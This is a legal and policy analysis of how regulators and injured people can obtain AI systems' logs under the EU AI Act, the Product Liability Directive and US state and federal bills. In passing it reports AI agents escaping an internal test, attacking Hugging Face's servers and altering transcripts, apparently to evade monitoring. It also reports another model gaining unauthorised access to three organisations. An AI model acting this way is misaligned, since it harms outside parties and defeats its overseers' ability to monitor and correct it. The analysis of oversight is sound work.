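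A company that fails to keep logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For small companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The list of offences that carry the €15 million maximum does not mention Article 21 or Article 73, so the penalty for refusing access to a log or failing to report an incident may depend on national law.

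### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

The Omnibus put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These include ChatGPT. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Some of its powers over these systems are well suited to getting logs.

The Office can order a company to retain all data it considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. The publishers suing OpenAI waited more than 16 months for a court to order something similar. The Office can also order the company to provide access to a system and explain it, which would help with the shorthand and missing times that made OpenAI's transcripts hard to read.

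The Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer, but it has to comply with a formal decision. During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records in any medium, question staff and seal rooms. The police can help if the company obstructs the officials, and some countries require a judge's authorisation.

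The fine for defying a formal decision can reach the same €15 million or 3%. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day. Cruise's fines came after investigators had the evidence, but a daily penalty gives a company a reason to hand over the log while it is still useful.

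All these powers are for checking compliance with the Act, so the Office has few grounds for demanding a system's logs if the Act imposes few duties on that system.

### Incidents involving general-purpose models

The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

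The Code of Practice sets out how its signatories should report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory's report should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report no more than 60 days later. The signatory also keeps the documentation for at least five years.

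The root cause analysis should give the Commission a much better account than Cruise gave NHTSA, but the developer still writes it. To check it, the Commission can use Article 91 to request any information it needs to assess the developer's compliance, which could include transcripts. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

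Under Article 101, a provider that ignores such a request, answers misleadingly or refuses access to the model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The article provides no daily penalty, and the AI Office's new inspection powers apply to AI systems, not to the models themselves. National authorities can't enforce the rules on these models, because Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for doing so.

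The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 requires developers to supply what the Commission asks for, although the title could suggest that answering was optional.

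In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says these questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen did not mention transcripts, so it isn't publicly known whether the Office has asked for any.

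### An agent that screens job applicants

The Act covers recruitment better than most uses of agents. Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and a system that profiles people for one of the listed purposes always counts as high-risk. Suppose in 2028 an employer's screening agent rejects most applicants who have taken parental leave. The agent's provider and the employer will each have to keep the logs they control. If the rejections amount to unlawful discrimination, they are a serious incident, because they breach EU law protecting fundamental rights.

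The national authority can ask the provider for the logs and demand the employer's. If the provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Office takes over and can order access to both the logs and the system.

The Act's powers to demand logs are weakest when a system runs on a model rented from another company. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the text of Article 75 reproduced by springlex. By the time the authority has tried everything else and waited up to 30 days for the Office, an AI company with a 30-day retention period will probably have deleted the prompts and reasoning. The authority could still learn about the model in general, but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

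An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with more duties than it expected. The agent's original developer normally has to help the new provider comply with the Act, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Developers can easily include this restriction in their terms of use, which would leave the employer responsible for a log it doesn't have.

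### A general shopping agent

An agent that compares prices and buys things for its user does none of the work listed in Annex III, so its provider doesn't have to log the agent's actions, keep the records for six months or report incidents under Article 73. If the agent orders 40 chairs instead of four, an authority can't use Article 21 to demand the transcript. The user has no duty to keep records either, because the Act doesn't treat people using AI for personal purposes as deployers.

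The authorities could still investigate whether the agent breaks one of the few rules that apply to it, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. A mistaken purchase would rarely raise that question.

Article 55 might apply if the harm were more serious. If the shopping agent bought a recalled car seat and a child was badly hurt in it, the developer of the underlying model might have to report a serious incident, since the definition includes indirect harm. But this would depend on the model posing a systemic risk and on somebody telling the developer about the accident. The agent's provider might be a different company with no duty to tell the developer.

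The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to assess. This listing does not require anyone to keep an agent's log. Whether the high-risk rules apply depends mainly on what a system is for, and a general agent can cause many kinds of harm without being sold for any of the listed purposes.

### Agents that escape from a developer's test

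The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, contains two exclusions that OpenAI could invoke. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. That exclusion probably wouldn't protect a company that develops models to sell.

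Article 2(8), which is much more important, excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI had not released the main model involved in the attack. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The attack reached another company's servers, but OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, so the escape fits this definition badly.

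The Commission can argue that the exclusion doesn't cover everything a developer does before release, because otherwise two of the Act's duties would lose much of their purpose. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before release. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, although the EU Court of Justice doesn't have to agree.

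About 5% of the agents ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim the Article 2(8) exclusion for those agents. The Commission could also ask for the transcripts to check whether OpenAI properly manages the risks of its released models. For a model that OpenAI never releases, though, the wording of Article 2(8) makes the exclusion hard to dispute.

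The attack also may not qualify as a serious incident under the Act, whose definition doesn't list cyberattacks. It would have to count as serious harm to property or fit another category. The Code of Practice does list serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary, and according to the Omnibus, codes of practice have only limited legal effect.

Legal commentators disagree about when the Act requires an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it required the one OpenAI sent to the Commission. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

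OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until this is clarified, a company can treat some reports as optional, and the Office may have to learn about unreported incidents from the press or the victims.

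Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt by stating that the exclusion for testing ends when a system affects anyone outside the test. Developers could still experiment freely in isolation, but they would have to report an escape and give the Commission the transcripts if it asked.

### Confidentiality and the people left out

Companies can't refuse an authority's request just because a log contains trade secrets, but Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep the data secure and must delete them once they are no longer needed for the purpose for which they were obtained. Deletion protects the privacy of everyone mentioned in a log, but it could hurt a victim who sues years later, when neither the company nor the authority still has a copy.

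The AI Office may use the information it gathers about AI systems under its new powers only to enforce the Act. It has to publish its decisions, including any penalties, but not the evidence. A company facing a finding of non-compliance can see much of the Office's file to defend itself, but the people its system has harmed have no equivalent right.

An injured person can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority doesn't have to show them the log. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected job applicant could use it even if a person made the final decision, whereas the right that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet covers only decisions made without human involvement. But the employer writes the explanation, and the right will be of little use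 until the high-risk rules start to apply. Victims need a court to get the log itself, and the EU's Product Liability Directive lets some of them ask one for evidence.

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents they need through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. Regulators outside the EU have no right to the logs, but the Commission and national authorities may share confidential information with those that have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Alabama, for example, would need such an agreement before the Commission could share OpenAI's answers with it.

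Journalists and independent researchers have no right to logs under the Act either. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, but the AI Act has no similar provision. Researchers can gain access if the Commission appoints them as experts. A group like METR could then examine a model without depending on its developer's goodwill, though confidentiality rules might prevent it from publishing as much as METR did.

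## The EU Product Liability Directive: disclosure to injured people

The AI Act gives injured people no right to see an AI system's log, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some of them a way to get it. If they sue the manufacturer, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. If it doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The rules cover products, including software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

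### Proving a defect without the manufacturer's documents

Under EU law dating from 1985, manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In many European countries, injured people have had to rely largely on evidence they already held, because the courts have no general equivalent of US discovery. A judge may order a company to produce a particular document, but the person asking usually has to identify it, which is hard for someone hurt by an AI system.

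Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's existing rule on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), cites comparable German rules only in competition, copyright, patent and investor law.

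### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, a point lawyers used to argue about. According to the preamble in the text prepared for signature, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

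Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. According to the preamble, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

EU countries must pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with drafts and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Sweden's new law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till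 en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

These delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Once the deadline has passed, courts in a country that missed it must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't create a disclosure procedure that national law doesn't allow.

### What a claimant must show

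Article 9 applies once somebody has sued. The claimant must present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". According to the German bill, the claimant can usually meet this standard by setting out a coherent claim and pointing to concrete signs that make it somewhat likely. This is much less than proof, which the claimant could hardly offer before seeing the log.

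The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This includes documents the company has to create by compiling or classifying information it already has. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For an AI agent, the court might order a timeline of its actions with the model version and tool calls, but the claimant should also ask for the original log.

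The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering the interests of both sides and of third parties. The European Parliament and Council wanted to prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant information. A request for the care home's sensor readings from one room on one night should easily meet this test, but a request for "all materials" about a model, like Alabama's to OpenAI, probably would not. National law determines how specific a request has to be.

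A court can order a company to disclose documents even if they contain trade secrets. It can restrict who sees the documents and who attends the hearing, or allow access only to redacted versions. Under the German bill, at least one person from each side must have access, along with their lawyers, so the court could not deny access to an injured person who had sued alone. That person generally may not use or reveal the secret outside the case, even after it ends.

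The German industry federation BDI still considers the protection too weak. It warns of abusive lawsuits and wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestags (2026). The German government evidently expects few disclosure orders, since it estimates in its bill that they will cost companies about €26,000 a year in total and the courts about €35,000. Even costs many times higher would hardly indicate a large number of lawsuits.

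### The presumption of a defect

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires. The German bill applies this presumption only when the defendant has disobeyed a court order, so ignoring a letter from the victim would not trigger it.

Unlike the Benavides plaintiffs, a European claimant shouldn't need to show that a company meant to hide anything, because the article contains no requirement about the company's motives.

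The company can rebut the presumption by proving that the product was not defective. Under German procedure, raising doubts is not enough. The company could offer test results or evidence that a customer had changed the settings. However, the log would often be its best evidence, and a company that has withheld the log will have trouble persuading a judge with anything else.

A company can also accept that its product was defective but raise a separate defence, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer might argue this about behaviour that surprised everyone, including its own researchers. According to the preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. Countries may also exclude this defence, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

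### The care home's missing log

Suppose the care home is in Germany, the seller launched its monitor in January 2027, and the injured resident sues the seller. She has the line from the home's screen, her hospital records and a statement from the nurse who found her in the morning. That evidence should make her claim plausible. The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so, and the preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example.

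If the court orders the seller to produce the night's log and the seller refuses, the court presumes that the monitor was defective. The resident then doesn't have to prove whether a sensor, an update or the model failed, or find an expert to interpret records she has never seen.

She still has to prove her injuries and connect them to the defect. The monitor didn't make her fall, so the seller probably wouldn't have to compensate her for the broken hip. Her claim is for the harm caused by lying on the floor for hours.

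Article 10 also requires the court to presume the causal link once "it has been established" that the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A monitor that misses falls can be expected to leave a resident without help for hours. The article doesn't specify whether a presumed defect counts as established, though it probably does if the seller can't rebut the presumption. It also doesn't specify how to identify the defect when nobody outside the company has seen the log, so the resident would be wise to allege a specific one, such as a failure to detect falls. According to the German bill, the presumption covers the link between the defect and the injury but not the losses that follow, so she would have to show separately what her extra months of care cost.

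Whether deleting the log triggers the presumption may depend on when the seller deleted it. Deletion after the court's order should clearly trigger it. If the seller deleted the log after learning of the fall but before any order, it could argue that the log was no longer at its disposal. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because the presumption is meant to encourage disclosure and would do little if companies could avoid it by destroying evidence early. The seller's argument is much stronger if the log was deleted under a routine 30-day schedule before anyone had complained. The directive doesn't settle the point, and no court has yet had to apply it.

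The resident would have other options:

- The court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The preamble applies this to products that lack a logging function required by law. It would help her if the monitor couldn't keep a log, but not obviously if the seller had deleted one.
- If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. She wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works. But this rule applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", and a company with no log has little to disclose.
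- German procedure lets a court accept a party's account of a document that the other side destroyed to keep it out of the case. For this she would need evidence of the seller's intent.

She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The court can't order disclosure under Article 9 until she sues, and the directive doesn't require anyone to preserve logs in the meantime. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, once it applies, could run out long before then. As in the US, her lawyer should immediately ask the seller in writing to keep the log.

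The presumption can allow her to win compensation even if the seller never discloses what went wrong. Unless national law adds a further penalty, the directive lets a seller pay for one resident's injuries rather than reveal a fault in every monitor it has sold. Other care homes would then keep using the monitor without learning what was wrong with it.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim for their own injuries under the directive, although heirs, insurers that have paid out and organisations representing victims can bring the claims for them. So a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive against OpenAI.

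The harm must be death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological damage; damage to property not used exclusively for work; or the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own. The Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract because of her credit score would have no claim, and neither would a job applicant whom an AI agent rejected because of her age. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't change that.

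Chatbots are a harder case because, according to the preamble, information is not a product. If a European family sued over a suicide like Adam Raine's, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies were only information. The family could answer that they were suing over the software that generated the replies and its lack of safeguards. The family's argument seems better, since the preamble's examples of information are media files and e-books, whose contents are fixed in advance.

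The directive also doesn't cover claims that someone was careless, or services as such, except digital services that a product needs in order to work. If the care home had raised the alarm threshold too far, the resident would have to sue it under national law. Article 9 wouldn't give her the home's records, and national law also decides whether she can get evidence from companies she hasn't sued. She could sue the supplier of the underlying model as the manufacturer of a component, but only if she had grounds to say that the model was defective.

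### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make claims based on fault easier. It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. A victim could have asked for this before suing if the provider or user had already refused, and a court could also have ordered them to preserve the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did.

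The resident could have used these rules against both the care home and the seller, and before the log was due to be deleted. The proposal would also have helped people whose losses the product directive excludes. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, governments had shown little interest, and some people doubted that the EU needed the proposal once the product directive covered software. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says this may have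 influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Industry groups welcomed the withdrawal. Andreas Schwab, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted to see how the AI Act worked before adding liability rules, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. The Act doesn't give victims access to evidence, which makes this reason for delay less convincing. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Voss had worried about overlap with the product directive but thought it left enough gaps to justify a second law. He was right about the gaps, since the product directive doesn't help victims of discrimination and doesn't require anyone to keep a log until the victim sues.

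Both sides said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission argued that the AI Liability Directive would have produced one, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive set only minimum standards, so countries could have added different rules. Voss warned that there would be more fragmentation without it. His argument is stronger, because fault claims now depend entirely on each country's law. A regulation would address Virkkunen's objection because it would apply directly in every member state. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner has suggested one as an alternative, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*.

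## US state laws and bills in Congress: incident reports, review boards and access to logs

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but neither state's law lets officials demand the logs behind a report. Some bills in Congress would go further, and one would let the Commerce Department subpoena records. None had become law by early December 2026.

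### What California and New York require

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York State Senate followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and some of its key definitions now match California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

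Both laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but this excludes almost no popular chatbots.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
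| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
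| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| What the public can see | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |

Both laws require every company that trains such a model to report, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines.

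A report can be very short. The form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA's order required Cruise to file updates. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer could leave out an embarrassing detail, as Cruise did, without necessarily breaking that rule.

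Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company in Hugging Face's position could tell California about an attack without waiting for the developer to do so. The state is required to review developers' reports but not reports from the public.

### Whether the attack on Hugging Face counted

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York uses the same list:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
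- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July 2026 attack isn't known to have killed or injured anyone, which rules out the categories that require a death or injury. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify whether smaller harm can count as such a risk materialising, but the natural reading is that it can't, and nothing suggests that the attack caused harm on that scale.

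The deception category is harder to judge. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive the company. The agents also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. If they did this to hide their actions from OpenAI, it could count as subverting the company's monitoring. Several hundred agents jointly attacking another company would also be good evidence of increased risk. There is a reasonable case for reporting the incident under this category, but OpenAI could also reasonably dispute it.

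If the attack qualified and OpenAI recognised this by 20 July, when it copied the agents' message board, it had to report by 4 August. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so nobody can check whether OpenAI filed one by requesting a copy. The state's lawsuit relies on older laws, which is weak evidence that officials doubted SB 53 applied. OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission.

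The definition is much too narrow for incidents involving agents. If an agent emptied a thousand people's bank accounts or shut down a hospital's booking system, the incident would not meet the definition as long as nobody was hurt and the losses were well below $1 billion.

### Getting from a report to the log

Neither law requires a developer to keep its logs. Both have a five-year retention rule, but it applies only to passages a developer redacts from its published safety documents.

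A report can still help an official who has other powers. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so he could probably use his general subpoena power to check whether a developer should have reported an incident, which would be hard to do without reading the transcripts.

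SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They could tell investigators which records exist and what the company calls them.

New York has gone slightly further. Its new office may consider requiring additional reports, including "post-critical safety incident information". It could use this power to make developers preserve the transcripts as soon as they learn of an incident and submit them with the report. The wording is broad, though a developer might object that a power to require more reporting doesn't extend to raw logs. This is the most promising part of either law for investigators, but its usefulness depends on the rules the office writes.

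The RAISE Act also bars large developers from operating in New York unless they file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. This requirement is a little like the permit that gave California's DMV so much leverage over Cruise, but weaker. The office can fine a developer only $1,000 a day for failing to file, and the law doesn't let it cancel the registration of a company that refuses to share a log.

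### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has posted the July text on her website. It lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the sponsor.

The FRONTIER Act followed the Great American AI Act, which appears to be the bipartisan draft that Kelley (2026) described on 4 June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. That draft would have allowed federal law to override state AI laws for three years. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Great American AI Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours.

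The FRONTIER Act uses California's four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury, so any loss of control over a frontier model counts. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. According to California's complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and many of those incidents might have qualified too. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a brief escape with no consequences doesn't count.

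The bill contains no subpoena power. It would give officials access to records through a private assessor, in several steps:

1. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years hires an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.
2. The developer gives the assessor any unredacted records, and access to any staff and systems, that the assessor reasonably needs.
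3. After a critical safety incident, the department's Under Secretary for AI Security can order an extra assessment.
4. The developer and the assessor keep the assessment report and the materials supporting it for at least five years.
5. They show the unredacted report and materials to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General on request.

If this had been law in July, the assessor could have done much of what METR did, but without an invitation from OpenAI. Officials could then have read the transcripts the assessor relied on.

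They could not have used this access to get transcripts that the assessor never collected. The bill doesn't require a developer to preserve its logs while the Under Secretary decides whether to order an assessment, so a developer with a 30-day deletion schedule could delete them before the decision. The developer also chooses and pays the assessor. The bill includes licensing rules and yearly reports on the industry by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to limit that conflict of interest.

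The bill sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for denying the assessor access, but none for failing to keep the supporting materials or show them to officials. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but that would take time. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it.

Another part of the bill allows regulations to add to the contents of an incident report, so the Under Secretary could avoid most of these problems by requiring reports to include the relevant transcripts. The regulation would apply to every frontier developer, and withholding the transcripts could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

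The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order developers to suspend work on a model, including its internal use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which might include explaining what went wrong, as the DMV required of Cruise. But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, even if the developer had explained nothing. Refusing to hand over a log would not be a ground for suspension.

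Under the bill, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, disclosures about catastrophic risk or outside audits. This would probably displace the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the word "new" makes that open to dispute. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that failed to file them. The bill would not affect general laws, so Alabama and California could still subpoena OpenAI under their existing powers.

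### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government more direct access. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers. Their developers would have seven days to report a wide range of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive operators, resist being shut down or gain unauthorised access to other systems, even if nobody was hurt. Unlike NHTSA's crash reports, these reports would also cover near misses in which a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck or somebody else's actions prevented it.

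The department could inspect a developer's records and subpoena documents and testimony, but only to determine whether the developer had complied with the bill. This limit may matter less than it seems, because the department would need the transcripts to judge whether a report on the Hugging Face attack was accurate. A developer could respond that a few transcripts would be enough.

The power is weaker against other companies because it covers records held by "any developer or other person subject to this section", which probably doesn't include a cloud host or tool supplier. The bill also doesn't require anyone to keep logs.

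Under the bill, nobody could use a developer's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, or obtain either through discovery. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the bill itself. They could still use the information to respond to a danger.

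This goes well beyond the rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. Read literally, it could prevent a prosecution like Cruise's. The department could still impose a civil fine of up to $2 million a day for violating the bill, but removing the criminal risk would be a mistake, because companies need protection only for honest reports.

An injured person could still request the underlying logs in discovery, and a state could still subpoena them from the developer, because the logs exist before anyone writes a report. It is less clear whether a state could use a copy that the Commerce Department had obtained and passed on.

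| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Not on the House floor by mid-September 2026 | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2026 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Officials' access to records | Materials supporting an assessor's report | Inspection and subpoena to check compliance |
| Retention | At least five years for assessment materials | No requirement |
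| Confidentiality | Assessment materials exempt from FOIA | Reports exempt from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws |
| State reporting laws | Overrides them | No general override |

Neither bill was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a single sponsor for Moran's bill.

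Another House bill would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. A shared database could help developers avoid one another's mistakes, but a voluntary programme can't force a company to hand over its logs.

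### A review board for AI

After an incident is reported, somebody still has to investigate it. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A bill that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published in July would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026).

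The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members were federal officials and private security experts, and it investigated major cyberattacks to draw lessons for others. It had no subpoena power, so when it asked a company for documents and interviews, the company decided what to provide, just as OpenAI decided what to provide to METR.

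The board achieved a good deal this way. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated with the board, which concluded in its 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and the company's security culture was inadequate. The board also pressed Microsoft about its published explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft corrected the explanation shortly before the report came out, months after realising it was inaccurate.

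Nobody could establish how the hackers had got the key, and a subpoena would not have helped. Microsoft said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its log retention policies. The State Department had detected the intrusion using logs that Microsoft at the time provided only with a more expensive licence, so customers with cheaper licences could have missed it.

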